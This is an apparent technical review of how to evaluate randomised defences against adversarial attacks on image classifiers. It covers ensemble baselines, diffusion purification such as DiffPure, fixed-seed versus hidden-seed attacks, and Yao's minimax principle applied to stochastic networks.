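A model that votes over k seeds runs its network k times per answer. Comparing it with a deterministic model that runs once gives it k times the computation, which the designer of the deterministic model could also have used. The natural baseline is an ensemble of k deterministic networks that vote or average their outputs in the same way. Each attack step against an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 network gradients, so a budget of 2,000 gradients allows 100 steps. The same budget allows 100 steps against the stochastic model with 20 seeds per step.

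Another good baseline is one larger network that uses the same total computation. Croce and colleagues list three networks of increasing size from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), with robust accuracies of 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% on CIFAR-10, so extra computation can add several points of robustness without any randomness. An ensemble is not always the stronger choice, since the list also contains an ensemble of three networks with 51.56%, which is lower than many single networks.

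An ensemble of k networks needs k rounds of training, whereas a stochastic model can use one set of weights for all its seeds. The closest baseline for isolating the effect of drawing fresh seeds is the same model with its seeds fixed, which has the same weights and does the same k runs per answer. Lucas and colleagues argue that a truly robust defence remains just as effective when made deterministic.

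### Differences in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy also affects the comparison, because some papers leave out inputs that the model gets wrong before the attack. Gao and colleagues, for example, define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct predictions that stay correct under attack. Under this definition, a model can look more robust if it gets more of the vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack.

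Their theoretical example shows the effect. Each input is a single number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean −1 for one class or +1 for the other. The attacker can shift the number by up to 1. The basic classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. A randomised version first adds normal noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A third version adds the same noise but moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for the noise's mean.

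| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct | Accuracy under attack on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |

The last column is the product of the other two. (In one place the paper gives 67.7% for the second classifier, but its formula gives 70.4%.) All three classifiers are right on exactly half of the attacked inputs, so the noise has only lowered clean accuracy, even though the noisy classifiers appear more robust in the middle column. If the attacker can shift the input by only 0.5, the classifier without noise is also the most accurate under attack, at 69.1% compared with 60.9% and 63.8%.

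### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues use this example to argue more generally that there is a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A model is invariant to its own randomness if its prediction on every seed matches its prediction without any random transformation, in which case the randomness offers no protection. But a model that is far from invariant makes many errors on ordinary inputs, so designers train it on transformed images or take a vote over its predictions on many seeds. Both make it more invariant. In the example, a vote over many seeds turns the third classifier back into the first.

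They prove that in this setting robustness strictly decreases as invariance grows. But the proof uses the middle column and assumes a shift of up to 1, which makes accuracy under attack 50% wherever the designer puts the boundary, with or without a vote. The decline in robustness therefore comes entirely from the rise in clean accuracy.

The experiments on real images are better evidence for the trade-off. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images and attacked the classifier before and after training it further on transformed images. The extra training raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded on nearly 100% of images, so accuracy under attack must have been close to zero under either definition.

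One experiment on CIFAR-10 used attacks of 100 steps with 20 seeds each, aimed at one chosen label, against classifiers with added noise. At a noise level of 0.25, extra training raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the attack's success rate from 1.1% to 29.5%. The 1.1% should be read alongside the 14.7% clean accuracy, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. A model that gives almost every image the same label can resist an attack aimed at another label and still be useless.

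Gao and colleagues expected the same trade-off in diffusion-based purification, where removing the noise makes the model more invariant again. They couldn't test this, because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

If a stochastic model has higher accuracy under attack than a deterministic one and at least equal clean accuracy, clean accuracy is no reason to doubt the comparison. If its clean accuracy is lower, it should be compared with a deterministic model whose clean accuracy is similarly low, because deterministic training can also trade some clean accuracy for robustness. In either case, the main score should include all inputs.

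### Using the same inputs and seeds

Running both models on the same inputs reduces the noise in the measured difference. Suppose a deterministic model is right on 50% of 1,000 attacked images and a stochastic model, run once per image, is right on 53%. If the evaluator drew separate images for each model, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. If both models received the same images, and the stochastic model alone was right on 6% of them and the deterministic model alone on 3%, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and the difference would be more than three standard errors from zero.

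To calculate this standard error, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's for each image and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n.

Sharing seeds helps in the same way when the evaluator runs one stochastic model under two attacks. Suppose attack A makes the model fail on 20% of seeds for one input, and attack B makes it fail on those seeds and another 5%. With shared seeds, measuring the difference in failure rate to a given precision takes about one-seventh as many runs as with separate ones. *DRIFT* used common randomness when it compared attacks with 5, 10 and 20 seeds per step. But if two models use their random numbers differently, giving both the same seed is unlikely to make their errors coincide, so the benefit mostly disappears. Each new input should still get new seeds, for the reason given earlier.

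### Random transformations and adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues compared their random transformation defence with two deterministic networks trained on adversarial examples generated during training, one using the original method of Mądry and colleagues and the other using TRADES, a later variant. Sitawarin's group also trained a version of their own defence on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ε = 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

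| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.41 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 78.25 | 37.10 | 81.90 | 45.30 |
| TRADES | 87.43 | 33.19 | 81.26 | 46.89 |
| Random transformations | 89.04 | 6.34 | 81.12 | 29.91 |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83 | 8.68 | 80.69 | 41.30 |

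Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is nearly the same for all four defended models, so it can't explain why the random transformations were 15 to 17 points less robust than the deterministic defences. The difference in computation can't explain the gap either, because it favoured the randomised models, which averaged 20 runs per answer.

The ranking on Imagenette depended on the attack. Random transformations had 70.79% accuracy under the baseline EOT attack, far above the 37.10% for adversarial training, but the stronger attack reversed the order.

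The comparison is less conclusive for the version that combined both methods. Sitawarin and colleagues trained it with 50-step attacks, although they found that such attacks need more than 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that longer training attacks might produce a robust model but required too much computation to try. The CIFAR-10 gap between 41.30% and 45.30% is also fairly small for 1,000 test images. Their interval of ±0.49 points covers only the variation between 10 scoring runs. If the two models had received different images, the standard error of the gap could be as high as 2.2 points.

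### AutoAttack on a randomised model

AutoAttack would have given the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10. Its standard version, with EOT over 10 samples, left the random transformations with 61.13% accuracy, about 16 points above the 45.30% for adversarial training. Under the stronger attack, the defence was 15 points below adversarial training.

The main reason given earlier was that AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried counting an Imagenette image as broken if the model misclassified it at any point during the attack. This rule favours the attacker, but accuracy was still 77.34%, above the 70.79% for the simpler baseline attack on new seeds. So besides stopping early, AutoAttack must have missed perturbations that the baseline attack found.

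AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomised models, which uses only two of its gradient attacks and takes 20 samples per step. It did even worse, lowering accuracy only from 89.04% to 88.62% when Sitawarin and colleagues scored its examples on new seeds. Even a better rule for selecting examples, like the one Liu, Liu and colleagues released in *AutoAttackFix*, can't select perturbations that the search never finds.

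### The RobustBench rule

RobustBench excludes randomised models partly because they are difficult to attack reliably. In the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers with a "fully deterministic forward pass". They also exclude models whose gradients are generally zero and models that run an optimisation procedure for each input. They acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if a reliable standard evaluation appears.

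The project's later documentation, which lists models published as late as 2024, keeps the rule that the forward pass must be deterministic. It says that defences that break the restrictions often only make gradient attacks harder, except for those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing. The exception is only to this criticism, and the rule still applies to these defences.

For deterministic models, the RobustBench leaderboard team runs AutoAttack independently of each model's designers, invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Stochastic models have no equivalent public test, so their published figures often come from attacks that their own designers chose.

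### What a comparison should report

| Item | Details to give for both models |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Norm and ε, access to gradients, and knowledge of the seed |
| Test inputs | Number of inputs, and whether both models received the same ones |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the same inputs before the attack, with the same scoring rule |
| Attack | Loss, step size, number of steps, seeds per step and restarts |
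| Budget | Total gradients and other model runs per input, with accuracy at several budgets |
| Computation per answer | Size of the network and number of runs |
| Scoring | Scoring rule, number of test seeds, and whether the attack had used them |
| Difference | Gap in accuracy, with a standard error from the differences on each input |

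## How much measured robustness disappears when the seed is known?

Researchers have most often compared stochastic models with their fixed-seed versions in work on diffusion-based purification. For one such defence, DiffPure, and a close variant, published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen from about 71% to about 17%. Better gradients caused most of the early drop, and only the last drop came from giving the attacker the seed.

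### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a generative model that has learned to remove noise from images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which puts such a model in front of an ordinary classifier. The defence first adds noise to the input x:

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z,

where z is a vector of standard normal noise, and ᾱ starts at 1 and falls as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small changes, while the removal steps restore a normal-looking picture.

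For CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs a tenth of the full noising process, which brings ᾱ to about 0.90. On a scale of 0 to 255, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, while the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8. More noise would hide the attack better but also destroy what the picture shows.

In DiffPure, each removal step also adds a little new noise, so a purifier with 100 removal steps uses roughly 100 noise vectors as its seed. When Nie and colleagues tried deterministic removal steps instead, clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that the lower randomness caused the drop in robust accuracy.

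Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, from an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 to about 3.6. With the seed fixed, however, the purifier pulled neighbouring images closer together. A cloud of slightly altered copies of one image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so an attacker's change is less likely to affect the label.

### From 70.64% to 45.83%

The attacker did not know the seed in any of the first three estimates. They differ mainly in how the evaluators computed gradients.

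Computing a gradient through 100 removal steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process. Its gradients are only as accurate as the numerical solver. Using these gradients in AutoAttack with 20 seeds per step, they measured 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 images, 5.4 points above the best deterministic network of the same size trained without extra data.

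*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with gradients from a surrogate, a purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and so fits in memory. The evaluation used 512 images and 20 seeds per attack step. Under 200 steps of PGD, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The choice of attack also mattered, since robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack with the surrogate.

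*ADBM* (2024) avoided the approximation. Its attack computes full gradients by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes more computation. Under PGD with many steps and many seeds per step, DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy, compared with 90.49% on clean inputs. This is close to the 46.84% measured with the surrogate, which suggests that the surrogate weakened the attack only slightly. Liu and colleagues got 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 seeds per step, down from 55.96% in their standard attack with 20 steps and 10 seeds per step.

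The 16.8% is for a different attacker and probably a different model. Liu and Wei attribute it to Liu and colleagues, who gave the attacker every noise vector that the purifier would use in the test. They tested two purifiers that followed the DiffPure design but used a smaller diffusion network. One removed noise deterministically and lost almost all its robustness, so the 16.8% presumably belongs to the other, which is based on a diffusion model called DDPM. The DDPM version's robustness was 47.27% under the standard attack with a hidden seed. The 16.8% should be compared with that figure, not with DiffPure's 70.64%, so revealing the seed lowered robustness by about 30 points.

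### The fixed-seed protocol

The forerunner of the fixed-seed protocol is the check that Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019, in which the evaluator fixes a defence's randomness to expose a faulty attack. The protocol uses the same step to measure the model. Liu and Wei carry it out as follows:

1. Choose a base seed, such as 0.
2. Before each noise draw, compute a number from the base seed, the image's position in the test set, the phase and the step, and reset the random generator to it.
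3. Run PGD on the image. Every gradient now uses the same noise.
4. Score the perturbed image with that noise as well.
5. Repeat with other base seeds. They used three.

The result is the robust accuracy against a known-seed attacker. EOT is unnecessary because there is no randomness to average over. Each image also gets its own noise, so one unlucky draw can't affect the whole test set.

### What Liu and Wei measured

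Liu and Wei tested the DDPM purifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, and a larger purifier on 200 ImageNet images with ε = 4/255. Their attacks took 40 steps, and the EOT versions used 15 seeds per step. On ImageNet, exact gradients were too slow to compute, so they used BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Seeds in the attack and the test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
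|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0 | 67.2 |
| Attack on one fixed seed, test on another | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| New seed for each attack step and for the test | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| EOT, then a new seed for the test | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Same fixed seed for both | 23.7 | 29.5 |

On ImageNet, an attack built on one seed had almost no effect when the model used another. Each EOT figure comes from a single run because the attack takes so much compute. The ImageNet figures are based on only 200 images, so their standard error is about 3 points.

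They then write robustness as a sum:

robust accuracy with a hidden seed = robust accuracy with a fixed seed + remainder.

They call the first part "bona fide robustness" and attribute the remainder to gradient masking, meaning that adversarial inputs exist but the gradients do not lead the attacker to them. The equation is true by definition, because the remainder is whatever is left over. On CIFAR-10, the remainder is 48.2 points for the attack with one new seed per step and 35.6 points for EOT. Both attacks targeted the same model, so the remainder depends on the attack as well as the model.

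The robustness that remains when the seed is fixed does seem to reflect how much the purifier shrinks differences between nearby images. Liu and Wei measured the distance between two such images after purification as a fraction of their distance before. Across three purifiers, fixed-seed accuracy fell from 34.9% to 23.7% to 10.9% as this fraction rose from 0.195 to 0.231 to 0.281.

To explain the remainder, they compared the directions of the perturbations. The correlation was 0.08 between perturbations built on two different fixed seeds and 0.17 between an EOT perturbation and a fixed-seed one. Attacks whose perturbations correlated more with the fixed-seed perturbation left a smaller remainder.

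This fits their geometric model, in which a perturbation of a given length succeeds if it points closely enough in one direction. They tested the model on the classifier without a purifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial one. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a tenth of the interpolation, so the threshold for how closely a perturbation must point in that direction is fairly sharp.

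### How high could the correlation go?

A hidden-seed attacker can't reach a perfect match of 1 unless the best perturbation is the same on every seed, so 1 may be too high a standard for Liu and Wei's judgment that 0.17 is far from optimal.

The highest possible value follows from their own measurements. Let uᵣ be the fixed-seed perturbation for seed r, scaled to length 1, and let v be any perturbation of length 1 that the attacker chooses before the draw. The average correlation between them is

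Eᵣ[ uᵣ · v ] = Eᵣ[ uᵣ ] · v ≤ ‖ Eᵣ[ uᵣ ] ‖.

For two independent seeds r and s, the average of uᵣ · uₛ equals ‖ Eᵣ[ uᵣ ] ‖². That is the quantity they measured between two fixed seeds, at 0.082. The limit is therefore √0.082, or about 0.29. (The measurement is an average over images, whose limits may differ, but the average limit can't be higher than this.)

So the EOT attack reached more than half of the highest correlation possible for any hidden-seed attack. Liu and Wei predict that EOT with many more samples would have a higher correlation and reduce accuracy further. That is plausible, but the correlation could not rise above about 0.29. None of their hidden-seed attacks had a correlation above roughly 0.2, so the accuracy at 0.29 is unknown.

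The correlation also predicts attack success only imperfectly. An image may have several adversarial directions on each seed, and the fixed-seed attack finds one of them. A perturbation could therefore fool the model on many seeds without resembling any of the perturbations that PGD found for the individual seeds.

Their objection that EOT is still a transfer attack has a similar weakness, because it applies to any attack made without knowing the seed. They also argue that EOT optimises against the averaged system and is then tested on a single run, but this is true only of attacks that average outputs rather than losses.

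### The hidden-seed attack was too weak

A comparison of two papers gives better evidence that part of the remainder comes from a poor attack. Liu and colleagues tested nearly the same system as Liu and Wei, with a DDPM purifier, the same type of classifier and similar clean accuracy (85.94% and 86.0%). Their standard attack used 200 gradients per image, a third of the 600 in Liu and Wei's EOT attack, but lowered accuracy further, to 47.27% rather than 59.3%. With 200 steps and 20 seeds per step, accuracy fell to 41.02%.

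The step size probably explains much of the difference. Liu and Wei list a relative step size of 0.01/0.3, so each of their 40 steps moves a colour value by a thirtieth of ε. If every step goes the same way, they total 1.33ε, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range. With noisy gradients, many steps cancel. If the sign is right on 60% of steps, or 24 out of 40, the net movement is 8 steps, about a quarter of ε. Liu and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/4, so theirs could cover the range even if many steps went the wrong way.

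The lengths of the perturbations support the same conclusion, because the attacks used little more of the allowed range than random noise does. Changing every colour value by the full 8 steps would give an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Random noise within that range has a length of about 1.00, and the perturbations from PGD and from PGD with EOT had lengths of 1.08 and 1.19.

Replacing 59.3% with 41.02% reduces the CIFAR-10 remainder from about 36 points to 17. This correction is only rough because it mixes figures from two papers. If the 16.8% does belong to the DDPM version, the figures from Liu and colleagues alone give a remainder of about 24 points.

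The 29.5% accuracy that remains on ImageNet with a fixed seed is even less reliable, because BPDA is a weak attack on these purifiers. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, but 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim used the same ε and type of classifier as Liu and Wei, and DiffPure's accuracy under their PGD attack was 38.71%, about 20 points below the 59.0% under BPDA with EOT. The fixed-seed figure is probably too high for the same reason, so the true size of the gap on ImageNet is unclear.

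Even the best of these hidden-seed attacks may not have converged. When Liu and colleagues went from 20 steps and 10 seeds to 200 steps and 20 seeds, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points for all three CIFAR-10 purifiers and by nearly 12 points for an ImageNet one. The longer ImageNet attack took about a week on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images, which helps explain why nobody has kept adding steps and seeds until accuracy levels off.

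### Why did another fixed-seed DiffPure keep 67%?

Lucas and colleagues ran a similar experiment two years earlier and drew the opposite conclusion. Their DiffPure model kept 88% under attack with random noise and 67% when they reset the seed before each prediction. Since 67 is about three-quarters of 88, they concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic removal of noise. Liu and Wei's fixed-seed figure of 23.7% is only a third of their 71.9%, or 40% of their figure under EOT.

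Weak gradients are a likely cause. Lucas and colleagues used the published DiffPure code and the PGD component of AutoAttack, and do not report averaging over seeds for this attack. The attack had hardly any effect on the random version, whose 88% is close to DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 89%. Better attacks later brought DiffPure below 47% with the seed still hidden, so the original attack probably also missed many adversarial examples on the fixed version.

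Their experiment with two seeds shows directly that the attack missed usable perturbations. The purifier alternated between two noise patterns, and accuracy under attack was 83%. Reusing the perturbations that the same program found in the one-seed experiment would have lowered accuracy to about 67% on one pattern. On the other, accuracy should be no higher than the clean figure of about 89%, so the average would be at most 78%. At least 5 points of the 83% were therefore due to a failed search.

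A second possible cause is that the attacker knew only part of the seed. Lucas and colleagues write that the initial noise is the only random part of DiffPure, and they describe resetting the seed for that noise. But the steps that remove the noise are also random in DiffPure as Nie and colleagues define it, and the reset may not have covered them. Liu and colleagues tested a DDPM purifier against an attacker with the same partial knowledge, and it kept much of its robustness. Rerunning the experiment with exact gradients and all the noise fixed would show how much each cause contributed, which can't be determined from the published description.

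### Is the remainder masking or a real benefit?

A hidden-seed attacker must find one perturbation that works on many seeds, whereas the fixed-seed protocol allows a different perturbation for each seed. Low fixed-seed accuracy means that most pairs of an image and a seed have an adversarial perturbation, but the perturbations for an image may differ from seed to seed.

For example, a fixed-seed test might measure 24% accuracy for two purifiers that differ widely in true hidden-seed accuracy. In the first, each vulnerable image has a single perturbation that works on every seed, but when the seed is hidden, the gradients are too noisy for the attacker to find it. Its true hidden-seed accuracy is also 24%, and any higher measurement is due to masking. In the second, each seed needs its own perturbation, which does nothing on other seeds. Its true hidden-seed accuracy is close to its clean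 accuracy, and the attacker can't lower it with better gradients.

Robust accuracy against the best known-seed attack is a lower bound on robust accuracy against the best hidden-seed attack, by the inequality between attackers described earlier. It can serve as an estimate of the hidden-seed figure only if the same perturbation is worst for nearly every seed, and a correlation of 0.08 between seeds does not support that.

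Even the lower bound requires a strong attack, because a weak one leaves the fixed-seed accuracy too high. For example, the fixed-seed accuracy of 67% from Lucas and colleagues is too high, since it exceeds the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured with the seed hidden.

Liu and colleagues take a position between these two readings. They point out that when gradients are noisier, the attacker needs more samples to estimate the average gradient accurately, and even an accurate average points further away from the best direction for any particular seed. An attacker can overcome the first effect with more computation, so the robustness it adds is masking. The second effect remains however long the attack runs, so an operator who keeps the seed secret benefits from it. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest counting robustness from randomness and robustness from purification separately and trying to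 improve both.

Stronger attacks removed about 18 of the 36 points on a nearly identical model, so present evidence suggests that some of the robustness Liu and Wei still measure with a fixed seed comes from masking or an underpowered search. The rest could have the same causes or be real. The data don't show that all of it is masking, but the fixed-seed figure is still the relevant one for any system whose seed an attacker can learn.

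### An experiment that would separate them

An evaluator could restrict the purifier to K known seeds and attack the average loss over all K at every step, which makes the attacker's objective deterministic. The evaluator would then score each finished perturbation on the same K seeds and again on new ones, and repeat the experiment with larger K.

On average, the two scores bound the true hidden-seed accuracy from below and above. The first is a lower bound because the best perturbation for the K seeds does at least as much damage on those seeds as the best hidden-seed perturbation would. The second is an upper bound because, on new seeds, the same perturbation may be weaker than the best hidden-seed attack. Both scores approach the true value as K grows.

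The five-seed toy model from the beginning has 60% accuracy against a known-seed attacker and 80% against a hidden-seed one. The hidden-seed attacker draws K seeds at random with replacement and picks whichever of the two shifts causes more errors on them, or no shift if neither causes any.

| Seeds used in the attack (K) | Accuracy on the same seeds | Accuracy on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
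| 2 | 64% | 87% |
| 10 | 72% | 80% |
| 100 | 77% | 80% |

When K = 1, the middle column gives the result of the fixed-seed protocol and the right-hand column gives the result of the single-seed transfer attack. Liu and Wei report 23.7% and 77.4% for these on CIFAR-10, so the results for larger K could fall almost anywhere between the two. The seed-cycling test by Lucas and colleagues nearly measured the middle column for larger K, but it used weak gradients and took the seeds one at a time.

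The lower score is valid only if the attack finds nearly the best perturbation for the K seeds. Running the attack with more steps and restarts helps check this, as does a test that Lucas and colleagues designed for deterministic models. They pick a random slice of the input space with one to six dimensions, search it on a grid and at random, and then run PGD within it. On a defence known to have misleading gradients, a single PGD run found only 63% of the images that at least one method showed to be vulnerable, while the grid search found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. With the K seeds fixed, the same test would show whether PGD misses perturbations that a grid or random search can find.

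The main obstacle is computation, since every attack step needs K gradients through the whole purifier. A first test could reduce this by using a purifier with five removal steps. Lee and Kim measured 44.77% for such a purifier, with random removal steps, using 200 attack steps and 20 seeds per step. If its two scores converged near 40% as K grew, most of the gap above its fixed-seed accuracy would be a real benefit of hiding the seed. If they converged close to the fixed-seed accuracy, nearly all of the gap would be masking.

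## Can using a random seed improve worst-case performance?

The purifier experiments leave open how much of the protection from a hidden seed is real, but theory can show when such protection is possible. Drawing a new seed on each run can perform better on its worst input than any single seed does on its own worst input, although it never beats the best single seed on a fixed collection of inputs.

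### Yao's minimax principle

Von Oswald and colleagues start from a result that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977. Let L(x, r) be the model's loss on input x with seed r. For any fixed distribution of inputs X and seeds R,

min over r of E[ L(X, r) ] ≤ E[ L(X, R) ] ≤ max over x of E[ L(x, R) ].

The middle term is the stochastic model's average loss over inputs and seeds. We can compute it by averaging each seed's loss over the inputs, then averaging the results over the seeds. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so at least one seed has an average loss no higher than the stochastic model's. The second inequality follows in the same way, with inputs and seeds swapped.

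For example, suppose a program sees 20 items, has room to store five, and must then recall one of the 20. In the table, lucky guesses don't count, and each item is assumed to be equally likely to be requested.

| Strategy | Success on average | Success on the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| Always store the first five | 25% | 0% |
| Store five that the seed picks at random | 25% | 25% |

An average over ordinary test inputs therefore can't show a benefit from randomness. If a stochastic model scores higher than a deterministic rival on such a test, at least one of its own seeds would score as high or higher, so the advantage comes from the weights rather than from drawing new seeds. (Finding that seed may be hard, and von Oswald and colleagues note that no general efficient method exists.)

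Some seed will also do at least as well as the stochastic model on saved adversarial examples that were built against the stochastic model. That doesn't make the model with that seed fixed more robust, because an attacker would build new examples for it. Robust accuracy averages over images but takes the worst case over perturbations, so it can show a benefit from randomness only if the evaluator attacks each model separately.

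### A condition for a strict benefit

Von Oswald and colleagues also prove that randomness lowers the worst-case loss under a certain condition. Let M be the lowest worst-case loss that any choice of weights can reach with a single fixed seed. Suppose that for some choice of weights, several seeds reach M, and no single input gives the highest loss for all of them. Then a model that picks one of these seeds at random has a worst-case expected loss below M.

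Any input has a loss of at most M on each seed, so its average loss is at most M. The average could equal M only if the loss were M on every seed, which would make the input a worst input for all of them. The condition excludes this, so every input has an average loss below M.

With infinitely many inputs, these averages might still come arbitrarily close to M. Von Oswald and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the loss is continuous and that the inputs form a closed and bounded set. Some input then has the highest average loss, and that loss is below M. (Their printed proof takes a minimum over inputs where it needs a maximum, but the argument works once this is corrected.)

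The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one seed has a loss of 0.9 on input A and zero elsewhere, while another has a loss of 1 on input B and zero elsewhere. Only the first seed is optimal, so the condition fails, yet choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the worst-case loss from 0.9 to 0.5.

The result also doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the benefit. Under the 0-1 loss, a deterministic model that errs on a single input has the same worst-case loss as one that errs on every input. A two-class classifier that ignores the image and picks a label by coin toss is right half the time on every input, so its worst-case success rate is 50%. A deterministic classifier with 99.9% accuracy has a worst-case success rate of zero. Worst-case scores should therefore be reported with average scores.

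Randomness can't help if some choice of weights, with a single fixed seed, already gives the right answer on every input. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore chose tasks that are too hard for their small networks to solve perfectly in one run.

### Training a network to use its seed

A network trained to minimise average loss has no incentive to use its seed. Von Oswald and colleagues instead minimise

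( (1/n) · Σᵢ [ (1/m) · Σⱼ L(xᵢ, rⱼ) ]^q )^(1/q),

where i runs over n training inputs and j over m seeds. The expression in square brackets is the loss on one input, averaged over seeds. The exponent q controls how much the hardest inputs count.

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. Let ℓ be the largest of the n bracketed losses. The sum of their q-th powers is at least ℓ^q and at most n · ℓ^q, so the expression lies between ℓ · n^(−1/q) and ℓ. As q grows, n^(−1/q) approaches 1, so the expression approaches ℓ. For two inputs with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, it equals 0.50 for q = 1, 0.75 for q = 10 and 0.79 for q = 100.

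This method approximates a worst case without searching for adversarial inputs, which is useful for tasks where gradients with respect to the input are hard to obtain. But it uses only the inputs in the current training batch, and a rare bad input may never appear in any batch.

The estimate is also biased, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. Raising a noisy average to the power q exaggerates its high values, so using few seeds pushes the estimate up. Using few inputs pushes it down, because the outer root is concave and a small batch often misses the hardest inputs.

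With m = 1, the bias removes any incentive to use the seed. The objective is then an average of the values each seed achieves alone, so Yao's principle applies again and some fixed seed does at least as well as a random one. The network can gain from randomness only if the objective averages several seeds before applying the exponent. This fits the experiments, in which the benefit appeared for m above 1.

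### The experiments

Von Oswald and colleagues compared four kinds of transformer:

| | One fixed seed | New seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average loss | deterministic baseline | free to use the seed, but with no incentive |
| q-norm loss | deterministic, trained on hard inputs | the proposed method |

They scored each stochastic network on each input by the share of seeds for which its top answer was correct. They reported the average share over all inputs and the share that 95% of inputs reach or exceed.

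The first task was associative recall, as in the storage example. The network read 8 to 20 five-bit values, each with its own key, and then had to return the value for one key. It had two layers and a fixed-size memory. Its seed was a string of 10 random bits attached to every input token, and training used m = 30 and q = 100.

In the second task, the network had to colour a cycle of 10 numbered vertices with three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Each vertex could exchange information only with its neighbours, and the network had too few layers for the vertices to coordinate fully. The loss was the sum, over all edges, of the probability that both ends had the same colour. Training used m = 10 and q = 10.

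In the third task, an agent searched for treasure on a 5 × 5 grid. It started in a corner and had 25 steps to explore, then returned to the start for another 25 steps in which it could use what it had learned. The seed was a vector of random noise at the beginning of the agent's input. Von Oswald and colleagues tried every treasure position and trained on the worst one, instead of using the q-norm. They used m = 10 and a gradient-free optimiser.

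They give the success rates only in graphs, so the next table describes the results for the proposed method in words.

| Task | On average | On hard inputs | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | lower loss than the fixed-seed network with the same objective | much better than that network | nearly perfect on virtually all inputs |
| Colouring | lower loss than that network once q exceeded 3 | much better than that network | close to 100% |
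| Grid search | close to the network trained on average loss | much better than the network trained on average loss | not reported |

Networks trained on the average loss ignored the seed in all three tasks. In recall and colouring, they were either right on every seed or wrong on every seed for nearly every input, and in the grid search the agent always took the same route. In recall with 20 values, the answers began to vary with the seed at about q = 16, and at q = 32 the network had some chance of success on every input.

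By Yao's principle, the lower average losses in the first two rows must come from training, not from drawing new seeds. The fixed-seed networks may have been harder to train on the q-norm, as in the grid search, where that baseline did not train properly. The grid experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of training on worst cases.

Yao's principle also limits how much the seed could help in the treasure search. If the treasure is equally likely to be in any of the 24 cells other than the start, even a route that reaches a new cell on every step takes 12.5 steps on average to find it. So for any randomised search, there is some treasure position that takes at least 12.5 steps on average to find. A single fixed route needs at least 24 steps to reach the last cell it visits, so randomness can at best roughly halve the worst-case search time.

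In the colouring task, von Oswald and colleagues also tried sampling each vertex's colour from the fixed-seed network's output probabilities, but this did not perform as well as the network with a random seed as input. This is probably because sampling draws the ten colours independently, whereas a network can use a seed to coordinate them. Colouring each vertex independently and uniformly at random produces a valid colouring only 1.7% of the time.

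### What the 95th percentile measures

The "adversarial" inputs in the first two tasks are the hardest ones in the ordinary input distribution, and no attack searched for them. This matters less for colouring, because von Oswald and colleagues evaluated all 181,440 ways to arrange ten numbered vertices in a cycle. The 95th percentile leaves out about 9,000 of the hardest cycles, but the same data contain the true worst case. In recall, 20 five-bit values allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, so an attacker might find inputs much worse than the 95th percentile of a random sample.

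The percentile also exaggerates the contrast with deterministic networks. A deterministic network is either right or wrong on each input, so it scores 100% at the 95th percentile if it answers at least 95% of inputs correctly, and 0% otherwise. A deterministic network with 94% average accuracy would score 0%, while a stochastic network that is right on 60% of seeds for every input would score 60%. When the deterministic recall network's score drops to 0% on longer sequences, its average accuracy may have fallen only slightly below 95%.

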